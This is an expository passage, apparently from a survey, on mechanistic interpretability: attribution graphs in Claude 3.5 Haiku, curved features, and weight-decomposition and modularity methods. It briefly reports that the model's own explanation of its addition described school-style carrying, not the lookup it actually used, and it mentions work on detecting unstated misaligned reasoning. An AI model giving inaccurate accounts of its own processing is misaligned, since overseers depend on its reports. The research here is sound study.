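Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=" with 95, and the graph shows it working along parallel paths. In one approximate path, latents for a number near 36 and a number near 60 feed a latent for a sum near 92. In another path, which handles only the last digits, a latent for "something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9" feeds one for "the sum ends in 5". Combining the two results gives 95.

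Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs an intermediate latent for the pair 6 and 9. A latent applies a threshold to a weighted sum, so its input is one quantity that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second. Write this as I(x, y) = p(x) + q(y). Then

I(1, 4) + I(2, 3) = I(1, 3) + I(2, 4).

A latent for "the sum is 5" should be active on both pairs on the left. Then the left side exceeds twice the threshold, so at least one pair on the right must exceed the threshold too, even though those pairs sum to 4 and 6. No latent can therefore detect a sum in one step, and the circuit first needs something like a lookup table. The same limit applies to ReLU neurons but not to gated ones. For whole numbers x and y, a neuron with gate x + y − 4.5 and up value 5.5 − x − y has a positive activation only when they sum to 5. A transcoder trained on a model with gated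 neurons might therefore need a step that the model doesn't.

The researchers again tested the paths separately. Suppressing the latents for "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path but left the approximate one mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit was unchanged, and the 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, when the same reasoning would give 92, and the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

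Lindsey and colleagues found that the same lookup latent was also active in a list of academic citations, where the year of publication follows from a journal's founding date and its volume number. For volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960, the model predicts 1995. Replacing the latent for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998. This is better evidence for a reusable part than the original sum, because the researchers had labelled the latent on one kind of text and it worked as labelled on another. When they asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described carrying the 1, as schools teach, and did not mention the lookup.

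### Planning a rhyme

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph traced the rhyme back to the line break before the second line, where latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line. The "rabbit" latents also helped produce "like" midway through that line, as a step towards a comparison with a rabbit.

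The team suppressed both words and added a latent for "green" at each token of the prompt in turn. Only the change at the line break affected the last word. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" at that point made the model end its line with the added word 70% of the time, and the model usually rewrote the rest of the line to fit. The team found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the dictionary lacked the relevant latents or the model does not always plan.

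Tests on small open models have mostly given different results. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes a rhyming circuit that begins the second line with little planning. Partway through the line, latents for "near the end of a line of poetry" activate and lead the model to attend to the end of the first line and produce a rhyme.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, repeated the steering experiment on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Steering again affected the rhyme at only one position, but this was at the end of the prompt, next to the rhyme. At the line break, the added word almost always became the first word of the new line and didn't change the rhyme. These cross-layer transcoders were ten to two thousand times smaller than Anthropic's, so they might lack latents for plans. Jacopin therefore ran a test without a transcoder,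 replacing the whole residual stream at the line break with the one from a poem that rhymed differently. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

If the small models stored a plan at the line break, this last test should have changed it. The results are consistent with the idea that planning appears only in larger models, and they don't contradict the finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku. However, that finding depends on a model and a dictionary that nobody outside Anthropic can examine.

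### From one prompt to the whole network

An attribution graph covers only one prompt, but the aim is to explain the whole network. Ameisen and colleagues tried to cover the whole network by calculating the weight between every pair of latents independently of any prompt, and found that many of the largest weights made no sense.

Overlap between directions is the likely cause. In the four-latent dictionary above, D picks up 0.48 of every unit of A because their directions are not perpendicular. When millions of latents share one stream, nearly every pair has some weight between them, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues got more sensible connections by multiplying each weight by a measure of how often its two latents are active at once, but this also promoted some pairs with almost no weight between them.

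Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) argue in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that the problem would remain even with a perfect set of features, because the features must still communicate through a stream with far fewer dimensions. They trained a one-layer transformer in which they could examine interference weights one at a time and measure whether each helped or harmed the model's predictions. Nobody has a clean wiring diagram of a large model's latents that holds across prompts.

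### Features that are curves

A dictionary represents each feature as one direction, active to a greater or lesser degree. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first posted by Anthropic in October 2025) reports a quantity in Claude 3.5 Haiku that does not fit this form. Much of the text that models train on has lines of limited width. To predict where a line ends, the model has to track how many characters the line already contains, though it receives only tokens.

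The team averaged the residual stream after an early layer for each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lay in order of count along a twisting curve, something like a helix, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. Each of ten latents was active over part of the curve, one at about 35 to 55 characters, for instance, and the next at about 45 to 65. At any count, two or three neighbouring latents were active, and their relative strengths gave the position between them. Together, the ten latents reproduced the curve well, with slight kinks.

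A single direction would be simpler, but it would make it hard for an attention head to notice that the line is nearly full. Heads compare two vectors by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up. If the model stored the count i and the line width k as lengths along one direction, the comparison would give i × k, which keeps growing and has no special value near the limit. Now put both on a circle, with i at the point (cos iα, sin iα) and k at (cos kα, sin kα). The comparison gives

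cos iα cos kα + sin iα sin kα = cos((i − k)α),

which is largest when the count equals the width. Rotating one of the points first makes the comparison peak when the count is a few characters short of the width. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do this with the real curve, each with a different offset, so that together they estimate how much room is left. A later stage stores the remaining room and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, and a flat boundary then separates "fits" from "does not fit".

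They confirmed the role of the six dimensions by intervening on them. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, they replaced the average position for 42 with the average positions for other counts, which changed whether the model broke the line. Removing the six dimensions substantially worsened predictions only where the next token was a line break.

A dictionary of directions can represent a curve, but only in pieces. A reader who took each latent for a separate concept would list ten features where the model has one quantity. An attribution graph then shows many edges between the latents for count and the latents for width, where the geometric description has a single rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra burden a "complexity tax". But the geometric description depends on knowing which quantity to look for. The team first tried to study the task without the graph and made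 little progress, because they were testing for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, and they used the latents to find the right ones.

The exact shape of the curve may matter less than the pictures suggest. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports fine-tuning a model to place its character counts on an idealised helix. The model's line breaks were then off by 7.3 characters on average, compared with 8.4 for a model tuned to place its counts on a straight line. Training directly on line breaking did best, with an average error of 4.6 characters, but it hardly changed how well the model's counts fitted the helix for counts from 20 to 300.

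### Dictionaries and tools in 2026

Training a dictionary for a large model is expensive, so most researchers depend on ones that companies release. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025) covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It has sparse autoencoders and transcoders for every layer. Their dictionaries contain about 16,000 to a million latents, of which 10 to 150 are typically active at a time. Cross-layer transcoders exist only for the two smallest models. Alibaba's *Qwen-Scope* has 14 groups of sparse autoencoders for seven Qwen models. People can browse latents from many of these collections on Neuronpedia, a public website that also hosts a tool for drawing attribution graphs.

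Anthropic routinely uses dictionaries to look through transcripts of worrying behaviour. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Der, Kamath and Thompson report that even a short transcript produces thousands of latent activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. They tried averaging the stream over a whole turn of conversation before training the autoencoder. On a puzzle that the model had got wrong, the most active latents of an ordinary autoencoder concerned digits and arithmetic, while the autoencoder trained on averages had a latent for incorrect answers to number puzzles. A judge model preferred the averaged latents as a description of a turn 77% of the time. However, they were less accurate for identifying one turn out of ten, at 74% against 95% for the ordinary latents.

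*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer method that does not use a dictionary. It trains one copy of a model to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. The resulting paragraph is easier to read than a list of latents, but it describes the model's state and does not divide the network into parts.

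Shone and Dunlap wrote in November 2026 that most interpretability tools still rely on learned features, other directions in the stream or verbal descriptions, and that few rely on neurons. McDougall and colleagues are less interested in new kinds of sparse autoencoder than in using the existing ones. Anthropic's team has moved further. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim used to be to decompose models fully into interpretable components, and that over the past year it has turned towards work with a quicker effect on safety, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not put into words.

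## The view that pieces of the weights are the parts

A transcoder can match a layer's output without computing it the way the layer does. People who decompose the weights want to study the layer without replacing it. They argue that the activations of neurons and latents are the results of a computation that the weights and nonlinear functions perform. A researcher who knows that a latent for Texas is active still doesn't know which weights made it active or what later weights do with it.

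*Interpretability in Parameter Space* calls this a "parameters-first" approach. Training stores everything a network learns in its weights, which can be written as one long list of numbers. Suppose the network has learned that the sky is blue. The weights responsible may be scattered over many neurons and several layers, but they form one pattern that a researcher could subtract from the list. Subtracting it should change the network's output on text about the colour of the sky and leave its output on other text the same.

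Bushnaq and colleagues give another argument against substitutes such as transcoders. A transcoder has much wider layers than the model, often with a different nonlinear function, so it can carry out computations that the original architecture could not. Its designer must guess in advance what form the model's computation takes. Decomposing the weights requires less guessing, because any combination of the pieces is a set of weights that the original network could have had. It also works on attention layers, which have been hard to decompose with transcoders.

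None of this settles where to cut, since many different sets of pieces add up to the same matrix.

### The methods of 2025

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in January 2025. Each APD component has one value for every weight in the network. For a given input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output. It then runs the network with only the k components that have the highest estimates and adjusts them until the output matches the original. Two further losses push the components to sum to the network's weights and to have low rank.

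The researchers tested APD on toy networks. One had 50 neurons and had to compute x + ReLU(x) separately for each of 100 inputs, only a few of which were non-zero at once. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions, and each component was spread over several neurons.

Every component in this method was as large as the network, so decomposing the 28 million weights of a small language model into 10,000 components would require storing 280 billion numbers. The results also depended heavily on k, which researchers had to choose without knowing how many components the network uses at a time. Gradients were another problem because they measure the effect of a tiny change, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing a part. For example, an attention head that already gives nearly all its attention to one token barely responds to a tiny change, even if removing the part responsible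 would move that attention elsewhere.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) addressed these problems with a method called SPD, which uses rank-one pieces of single matrices. A piece of a 3,072-by-768 matrix takes 3,072 + 768 = 3,840 numbers, compared with 2.4 million for the full matrix. SPD also drops k and the gradient estimates. It trains a function to predict how far each piece can be turned down on a given input, and tests the predictions by turning pieces down by random amounts. SPD worked on APD's toy networks and on two harder ones that APD could not handle, including one with computations spread over three layers.

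SPD also corrected an earlier result from APD. In the network with 100 functions, APD had split the output matrix into about 100 components, roughly one per function. SPD found 50 pieces that were all active together, in effect a single large component. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that APD's answer was wrong and attributed the error to a poor choice of k. They had not been sure beforehand of the right answer for this matrix, so this toy network was a weaker check than one whose mechanisms are known in advance.

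A rival method from 2025, loss-landscape decomposition, also looks for low-rank directions in the space of weights. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey start from a loss that compares the network's output with a baseline output. For each input, they compute the gradient of this loss, which describes how the loss would respond to small changes in the weights. They look for a set of directions that lets them rebuild each gradient from only a few members of the set. Like APD, this method relies on the effects of small changes, whereas SPD directly tests what happens when pieces are removed.

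### How VPD works

SPD's random tests were not strict enough for language models. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging way to turn down the supposedly unneeded pieces, they could make the model's predictions worse than random guessing. In spring 2026 they published adversarial parameter decomposition (abbreviated VPD because APD was taken), which includes such a search in the training.

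VPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one pieces and a remainder Δ:

W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

Piece c reads the matrix's input along the direction V_c and writes the result along U_c. The matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so that mechanisms with overlapping directions can have separate pieces.

A second network, the causal importance function, looks at the model's activations and gives every piece a number g from 0 to 1 at each token. If g is 0, it should be possible to remove the piece, wholly or partly, without changing the model's output. If g is 1, the piece has to stay. To test these predictions, VPD multiplies each piece by a mask

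m = g + (1 − g) × r,

where r is any number from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 0.2 can have any mask from 0.2 to 1, and r = 0.5 gives 0.6. A piece with g = 1 always has a mask of 1. The remainder counts as unneeded everywhere, so its mask can take any value from 0 to 1. VPD runs the model with the masked matrices and compares its next-token probabilities with the original ones. Where they differ, training adjusts both the pieces and the importance function.

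The importance function is a large transformer. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model it was used on. It might therefore be able to produce the right outputs by selecting pieces cleverly, whatever the pieces were. This would be a serious problem if the test kept only the selected pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues say that a nearly perfect match under such masks is trivial to achieve by training for it. VPD guards against this by letting unselected pieces return at any strength, so a selection that works only when everything else is switched off fails the test.

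### How the data choose between two splits

The identity matrix shows how VPD chooses between exact splits. One split has a piece that copies the first entry of the input and a piece that copies the second. The other has a piece that reads the sum of the entries and a piece that reads their difference. On the input (3, 0), the piece that copies the second entry reads 0 and writes nothing, so its mask can take any value. In the other split, the sum piece writes (1.5, 1.5) and the difference piece writes (1.5, −1.5), so both are needed to produce (3, 0).

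| Input | Copying pieces needed | Sum and difference pieces needed |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 1 |
| (2, −2) | 2 | 1 |
| (3, 1) | 2 | 2 |

The copying pieces give the lower loss if the matrix mostly receives inputs like the first two, while the sum and difference pieces do if it mostly receives inputs like the next two. Both splits are algebraically valid, and VPD chooses between them based on which parts the network needs together on real text.

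### Pieces that cancel

VPD has to test combinations because parts can cancel, as they do in the counting network on the input (1, 1). If we split the network's last step, h1 − 2·h2, into one piece that reads h1 and another that reads h2, the first contributes +2 and the second −2.

| Mask on the +2 piece | Mask on the −2 piece | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
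| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 1 |

Only masks that turn both pieces down equally leave the output at 0, so both must have an importance of 1.

Marking them as unneeded would cause a problem when the researcher combined explanations of different inputs. On (0, 1), the network needs only the piece that reads h1. A combined explanation of (0, 1) and (1, 1) would therefore keep that piece and drop the other, and the remaining network would output 2 on (1, 1).

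The stricter test can also lead to a better split. A single piece could read h1 − 2·h2. On (1, 1) it reads 0 and can be removed, so it is needed on only two of the four inputs. The two separate pieces are needed four times in total, because the piece for h1 matters on three inputs and the piece for h2 on one. If VPD only removed idle pieces together, neither separate piece would be needed on (1, 1), and the total would be two for both splits.

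A language model has too many pieces to try every combination, so VPD samples masks in two ways. It draws some at random and finds others with an optimiser that changes the masks step by step to do as much damage as possible. Random masks alone can miss large effects. Suppose 50 idle pieces each add 0.1 to some output and another 50 each subtract 0.1, so that they cancel. Random masks would typically shift the output by about 0.3, but removing only the 50 that subtract would shift it by 5.

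The same example shows how the adversarial test can be too strict. If a network packs many mechanisms into few dimensions, idle mechanisms will leave small traces of this kind, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't want to call every one of them necessary. They want the optimiser to find faults that recur across many texts rather than exploit the noise in one, so during training it carries its masks over from one batch of text to the next. They haven't settled how strict the test should be, and a long enough search still breaks the finished decomposition.

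### The five losses

VPD's training loss is a weighted sum of five terms.

| Term | What it measures | What it enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Change in the output under the most damaging masks found | Unneeded pieces really are removable, even in the worst combination |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Change in the output under random masks | The same for typical combinations |
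| Importance minimality | Sum of g^p over all pieces and tokens | Few pieces are needed at each token |
| Frequency minimality | An extra charge for pieces that are needed often | A piece does not combine several separate jobs |
| Remainder size | Squared size of the entries of Δ | The pieces add up to the original weights |

The reconstruction terms counter the importance minimality term, since without them the importance function could give every piece a 0. The minimality term is also needed, because the function could otherwise give every piece a 1 and pass every test.

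The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At first, a piece with importance g = 0.1 adds only 0.1² = 0.01 to the penalty, which makes training easier. By the end it adds 0.1^0.4, or about 0.4, so pushing small importances all the way to zero lowers the penalty much more.

The frequency term deals with a weakness of rank-one pieces. Two pieces that write along the same direction add up to another rank-one piece:

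U V₁ᵀ + U V₂ᵀ = U (V₁ + V₂)ᵀ

If two pieces do unrelated jobs on different texts, one merged piece can do both. The importance minimality penalty doesn't favor separating them, because it is the same for one piece needed at eight tokens as for two pieces needed at four tokens each. The frequency term does favor separating them. Its penalty for a piece needed at s tokens is s × log₂(1 + s), which is 8 × log₂ 9, or about 25, for the merged piece and 8 × log₂ 5, or about 19, for the two separate pieces together. Splitting lowers this penalty only if the jobs occur at different tokens. If both pieces were needed at all eight tokens, splitting would double the penalty.

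### A language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to all 24 attention and MLP matrices in their four-layer model, but not to the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. They started with 38,912 pieces, and about 10,000 were still in use after training. On average, 205 of these, or about 2%, have an importance above zero at a given token. The first layer has 3,709 pieces in use and the second only 848.

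VPD allows more pieces than a matrix has dimensions, but across all the matrices it used fewer pieces than dimensions. Each of the 24 matrices can have a rank of up to 768, for a total of 18,432, nearly twice the number of pieces in use. If the matrices are close to full rank, the pieces in use cannot rebuild them exactly, and a substantial part of the weights must lie in the remainder or in pieces that VPD almost never counts as needed.

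Many of the pieces are easy to describe. One is important on "and", "or", "but" and "&". Several in a third-layer MLP matrix are important on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all on colons elsewhere. The team later edited one of them to change which emoticons the model writes.

To measure this more systematically, Bushnaq and colleagues used an intruder test. They gave a language model several passages on which a piece is important and one on which it is not, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. VPD's pieces did about as well as the latents of transcoders trained in the usual way, but only after the team ignored importances below 0.1. They justify this cut-off by noting that removing pieces with such low importance barely affects the model's predictions. The test shows that the passages have something in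 common, but not what the piece does.

The amount of computation VPD requires is a concern for anyone who wants to decompose a larger model. VPD trained on about 13 billion tokens, compared with 52 billion for the language model, but its importance function is eight times the size of the model, so the decomposition probably took more computation than the original training.

### Fewer parts than transcoders, at first

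A decomposition that needs fewer active parts for the same accuracy gives a shorter explanation. The team compared VPD with transcoders on this measure by replacing all four MLP layers at once and recording how much the model's loss rose.

Active parts are hard to count fairly because a cross-layer latent writes to several layers, while VPD uses pieces of two matrices for each MLP. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore counted active parts per module, active parts per reconstructed MLP output, and the total number of parameters in the active parts. By all three measures, VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did at the same count.

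But VPD trains on the model's final output, whereas transcoders normally train to match each layer's output. When the team retrained the transcoders on the final output too, VPD's lead disappeared. The best per-layer transcoders with 16 active latents raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD.

The retrained transcoders also had a weakness. They can receive either the stream as the original model would have computed it or the stream with the errors of earlier transcoders included. A faithful copy of each layer should do about equally well in both set-ups.

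| Method | Loss increase in its own set-up | Loss increase in the other set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained on the original stream | as low as 0.18 | about 2.9–3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on the stream with errors | as low as 0.32 | about 1.6–2.2 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors. This is direct evidence for the worry that motivates the approach, because the transcoders matched the model's output by doing something the model does not do. This finding applies less to transcoders trained one layer at a time. Each of those raised the loss by only 0.13–0.19 on its own, and all four together raised it by 0.56–0.99.

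### A poor result on larger models

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, trained VPD on one matrix from each of three larger models. They also tested a transcoder for a single matrix and their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD). Their intruder test gave these scores, where 0.20 is chance:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
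|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Single-matrix transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

VPD's pieces were no more coherent than chance on Gemma and barely more so on Qwen. Ignoring low importances, as Bushnaq and colleagues had done, did not change this. On Gemma, the pieces were also often active on the same tokens.

Tuning may explain part of the result. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the weight on importance minimality as one of the most sensitive settings, but Cao and colleagues used the same value for all three models. Cao and colleagues noticed that VPD often ended up with too many or too few active pieces, but running a version that corrected for this automatically did not change their conclusions. Their result is a good reason to doubt that VPD will work on large models without further changes.

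ASPD also splits a matrix into rank-one pieces, but it ties each one to a feature. It trains the pieces together with a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream, and each of the autoencoder's latents switches one piece on or off. The active pieces are trained to reproduce the matrix's output, so training does not require backpropagation through the rest of the model. Cao and colleagues point out that a transcoder fits the same description. Each transcoder latent acts as one piece, which reads along the latent's encoder direction, writes along its decoder direction, and switches on when the latent passes its threshold.

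Decomposing activations and decomposing weights are therefore more similar than they first appear. VPD differs in requiring that its pieces add up to the original matrix and that the output stay about the same when unneeded pieces are added back. ASPD requires neither. Cao and colleagues tried adding versions of both conditions to the single-matrix transcoder, and the results generally got worse. Conditions meant to make the pieces faithful to the weights may therefore make them harder to interpret. ASPD's better scores do not show that its pieces are the ones the matrix uses.

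### Rank is only a stand-in for simplicity

Bushnaq and colleagues want simple pieces, but they have no general measure of how much computation a piece involves. They describe low rank and low frequency as proxies and see no reason to think these are the best ones.

Rank can mislead because a single rank-one piece can merge several circuits. The team discusses a theoretical network in which 64 circuits fall into groups of eight, and the circuits in a group share an origin or a target. Each group's weights add up to a rank-one matrix, so without the frequency term VPD could produce eight pieces instead of 64. The team saw signs of the same fault in some real decompositions, where certain pieces seemed to do one job when their reading was strongly positive and an unrelated one when it was strongly negative, much like the two poles of Cammarata's neurons.

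A list of weight pieces also leaves out part of the computation. For the counting network, it would include the sum x1 + x2 but not AND, which a neuron computes from that sum with its bias and ReLU. The method finds what each matrix reads and writes, but Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that, beyond some preliminary measurements, they have not yet explained how the pieces interact at the neurons, where the network combines those quantities.

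### Circuits that are always on

VPD separates mechanisms using differences in when the network needs them, so it has little information for separating mechanisms that are always needed. Suppose every input to the identity matrix has two unequal, non-zero entries, like (3, 1). Then the copying pieces and the sum and difference pieces are all needed at every token. Both splits have the same importance and frequency penalties, so VPD doesn't favor either one.

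In a toy network with 100 functions, SPD found the right number of pieces for the output matrix, 50, but their directions looked like noise. Bushnaq and colleagues did not consider this a problem, because the 50 pieces always worked together and could count as one component. But two unrelated circuits in a language model would also appear to work together if both ran at every token through the same matrix, and treating them as one component would be a mistake.

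VPD can find a single circuit of this kind. In the 67-million-parameter model, one query piece and one key piece together direct attention to recent tokens, and they are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively. When several such circuits share a matrix, the minimality terms reward separating them if they are sometimes idle, and at different times. But if they are never idle, they will appear as always-active pieces in arbitrary directions, and a researcher could not tell from the pieces how many circuits there were.

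## The view that groups of neurons are the parts

Neurons, latents and pieces of weight matrices are small, and even a small model has thousands of them, so people who study them usually sort them into groups. Arora and colleagues sorted neurons into six groups to explain how a model names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, and Lindsey and colleagues grouped latents by hand to explain the same thing. The six neurons that Shilov and colleagues found for words after "an" mattered only as a group. If explanations end up using groups anyway, it makes sense to look for the groups directly.

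In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon gave a general reason to expect groups. He argued that complex systems tend to be nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions within a subsystem are much stronger than interactions between subsystems. He imagined a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Heat spreads quickly between the cubicles of one room but slowly from room to room. In the short run, the other rooms have almost no effect on a given room, and in the long run only their average temperatures affect it.

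A nearly decomposable network would be much easier to understand, because a researcher could study each group, or module, more or less alone, then treat it as a single unit and study how the modules interact. Simon also explained why such systems might be common. A watchmaker who builds stable subassemblies loses little work when interrupted, while one who assembles the whole watch in one go has to start again, and Simon thought evolution favours subassemblies for the same reason. This argument applies less clearly to neural networks, because training adjusts all the weights at once instead of joining finished pieces. So researchers have to test whether trained networks have modules.

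### Turning a network into a graph

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for modules using only the weights. They treated a network as a graph whose nodes are neurons. Wherever a weight connects two neurons, the graph has an edge, and the edge's strength is the size of the weight, ignoring its sign. They then divided the graph into groups and scored the division with a measure called the normalized cut, or n-cut:

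n-cut(X₁, …, X_k) = Σ W(X_i, rest) / vol(X_i)

W(X_i, rest) is the total strength of the edges that leave group X_i. The volume, vol(X_i), adds up the strengths of all the edges at each neuron in the group, so an edge inside the group counts twice. A low score means most of the strong edges lie inside the groups.

Suppose four neurons have the edges a–b with strength 3, c–d with strength 3, and b–c with strength 1. The total edge strengths at a, b, c and d are then 3, 4, 4 and 3.

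| Division | Strength of cut edges | Volumes | n-cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b}, {c, d} | 1 | 7 and 7 | 1/7 + 1/7 = 2/7 |
| {a}, {b, c, d} | 3 | 3 and 11 | 3/3 + 3/11 ≈ 1.27 |
| {a, c}, {b, d} | 7 | 7 and 7 | 7/7 + 7/7 = 2 |

Dividing by the volume keeps the score from favouring tiny groups. If a fifth neuron, e, is connected only to d, by an edge of strength 0.5, then cutting off e alone severs the least strength. But e has no edges inside its own group, so the score is 0.5/0.5 + 0.5/14.5, or about 1.03. Splitting the five neurons into {a, b} and {c, d, e} scores 1/7 + 1/8, or about 0.27.

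A large network has too many possible divisions to try each one, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, which finds an approximate answer. It computes eigenvectors of the matrix D⁻¹(D − A), where A holds the edge strengths and D holds each neuron's total edge strength. Each eigenvector assigns every neuron a number, and neurons joined by strong edges tend to get similar numbers. In the four-neuron graph, the first useful eigenvector assigns 1 to a, 0.75 to b, −0.75 to c and −1 to d. Grouping the neurons by sign gives the best division, with a and b in one group and c and d in the other.

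The graph omits biases and doesn't show whether a connection adds or subtracts. The counting network and the difference network have almost the same graph, even though they compute XOR in different ways. Only the edge from h2 to the output differs, with strength 2 in one network and 1 in the other.

### Trained networks against shuffled ones

Any uneven set of weights can be divided into groups to some extent, even if the weights are arranged at random. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffled the weights within each layer, 50 or 100 times per network, and clustered the shuffled versions too. They used twelve groups for the main comparison. Some networks had been pruned, meaning most of their weights were removed during training, and some had been trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step.

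| Network and images | n-cut after training | Average n-cut when shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 |
| Fully connected, digits, pruned, dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 |
| Small convolutional, digits, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 photographs, dropout | 8.84 | 8.28 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 photographs, pruned, dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet photographs | 7.80 | 8.21 |
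| ResNet-34, ImageNet photographs | 6.32 | 6.38 |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet photographs | 2.91 | 2.94 |

The researchers tested six ImageNet classifiers, and each was more clustered than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled versions. But the small convolutional networks were usually no more clustered than their shuffles, and training with a penalty on weight size could make a fully connected network much less clustered than its shuffles. When the researchers repeated the test on pruned, fully connected networks, dividing each into only two groups of neurons, none was unusually clustered compared with its shuffles.

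Even where the results are clear, the groups are far less insulated from each other than Simon's rooms. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's volume that leads out of it. For the digit classifier with dropout, that is 8.35/12, or about 70%. For VGG-16 it is 65%, compared with 68% after shuffling. The share is much lower for Inception-V3, at 24%, but it is also much lower for its shuffled versions, probably because its designers built it with parallel branches.

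The clustering seems to come from learning. Filan and colleagues trained networks on images of random noise with random labels. When there were too many images to memorise, the trained networks were no more clustered than their shuffled versions. When there were few enough, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels and were more clustered than every shuffled version. The task also made a difference. Some networks were shown two digits side by side and had to give the last digit of their sum. These networks stood out from their shuffled versions more than networks shown two copies of the same class, as one would expect if separate groups of neurons processed the two halves of the image.

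### Damaging a group

A cluster of neurons found from a network's weights may have no particular function. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They grouped neurons in image classifiers, either by their weights or by how strongly their activations correlated, then removed each group and measured the loss of accuracy. For each group, they also removed 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer for comparison.

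In every network they damaged, an unusually large number of groups ranked among the most important when compared with random groups. In VGG-16, removing a typical group found from the weights reduced accuracy by roughly 50% more than removing a random group. In a VGG trained on CIFAR-10, it reduced accuracy by only about half as much as removing a random group, and in ResNet-18 by slightly less. So the clustering finds some very important groups, along with many that matter less than random ones.

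If a group specialised in recognising dogs, for example, removing it should hurt some classes much more than others. Hod and colleagues rarely found this, and the damage was often more even across classes than when they removed random groups. But they found that a single artificial image could usually activate a whole group more strongly than it could a random group, which suggests that the neurons respond to related features. We should expect some of this when the groups come from correlated activations, since neurons that vary together are easier to activate together.

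Hod and colleagues present their tests as a way to screen for groups worth examining. The tests do not identify what any group does.

### Wiring, activity and function

The difference network shows how definitions of a module can disagree. Its two hidden neurons, d1 and d2, have equally strong edges to the same inputs and the same output, so their wiring is no reason to separate them. They are never active on the same input, so grouping neurons that are active together would separate them. Hod and colleagues' method would group them together, because it uses the squared correlation between the neurons' totals before the ReLU. d1's total, x1 − x2, is always the negative of d2's, x2 − x1, so the squared correlation is 1. Grouping neurons by function gives different results depending on which function is chosen, since both neurons are needed to compute XOR on all inputs, but only d1 is needed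 for the input (1, 0).

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) argue that a module can be defined only by its function. They also object to treating neurons as the members of modules, because a neuron may do little more than carry signals for two computations that use separate weights.

They therefore look for subnetworks made of individual weights. After training a network, they freeze its weights and choose one part of its task, such as addition in a network that can add and multiply. They then train a mask that keeps or removes each weight, with a penalty for every weight kept. The remaining weights form a subnetwork that can do the chosen part. To check whether the rest of the network needs those weights, they invert the mask, removing the weights it had kept.

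Networks that learned both addition and multiplication used partly separate weights for the two operations, especially in the middle layers. In another experiment, a feedforward network and a recurrent network each received four numbers and had to output a + b and c + d. Both learned addition twice, once for each sum. When the researchers removed the weights for a + b from the feedforward network, its accuracy on that sum fell to 20%, but its accuracy on c + d was still 94%. In the recurrent network, the figures were 2% and 100%.

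Csordás and colleagues suggest that routing makes reuse difficult. To reuse one adder, the network would have to bring both pairs of numbers to it in the same form and send each result to the right place. The weights that transform the numbers would also have to do this routing. A list of the network's modules may therefore not be short, since one function may appear on it several times.

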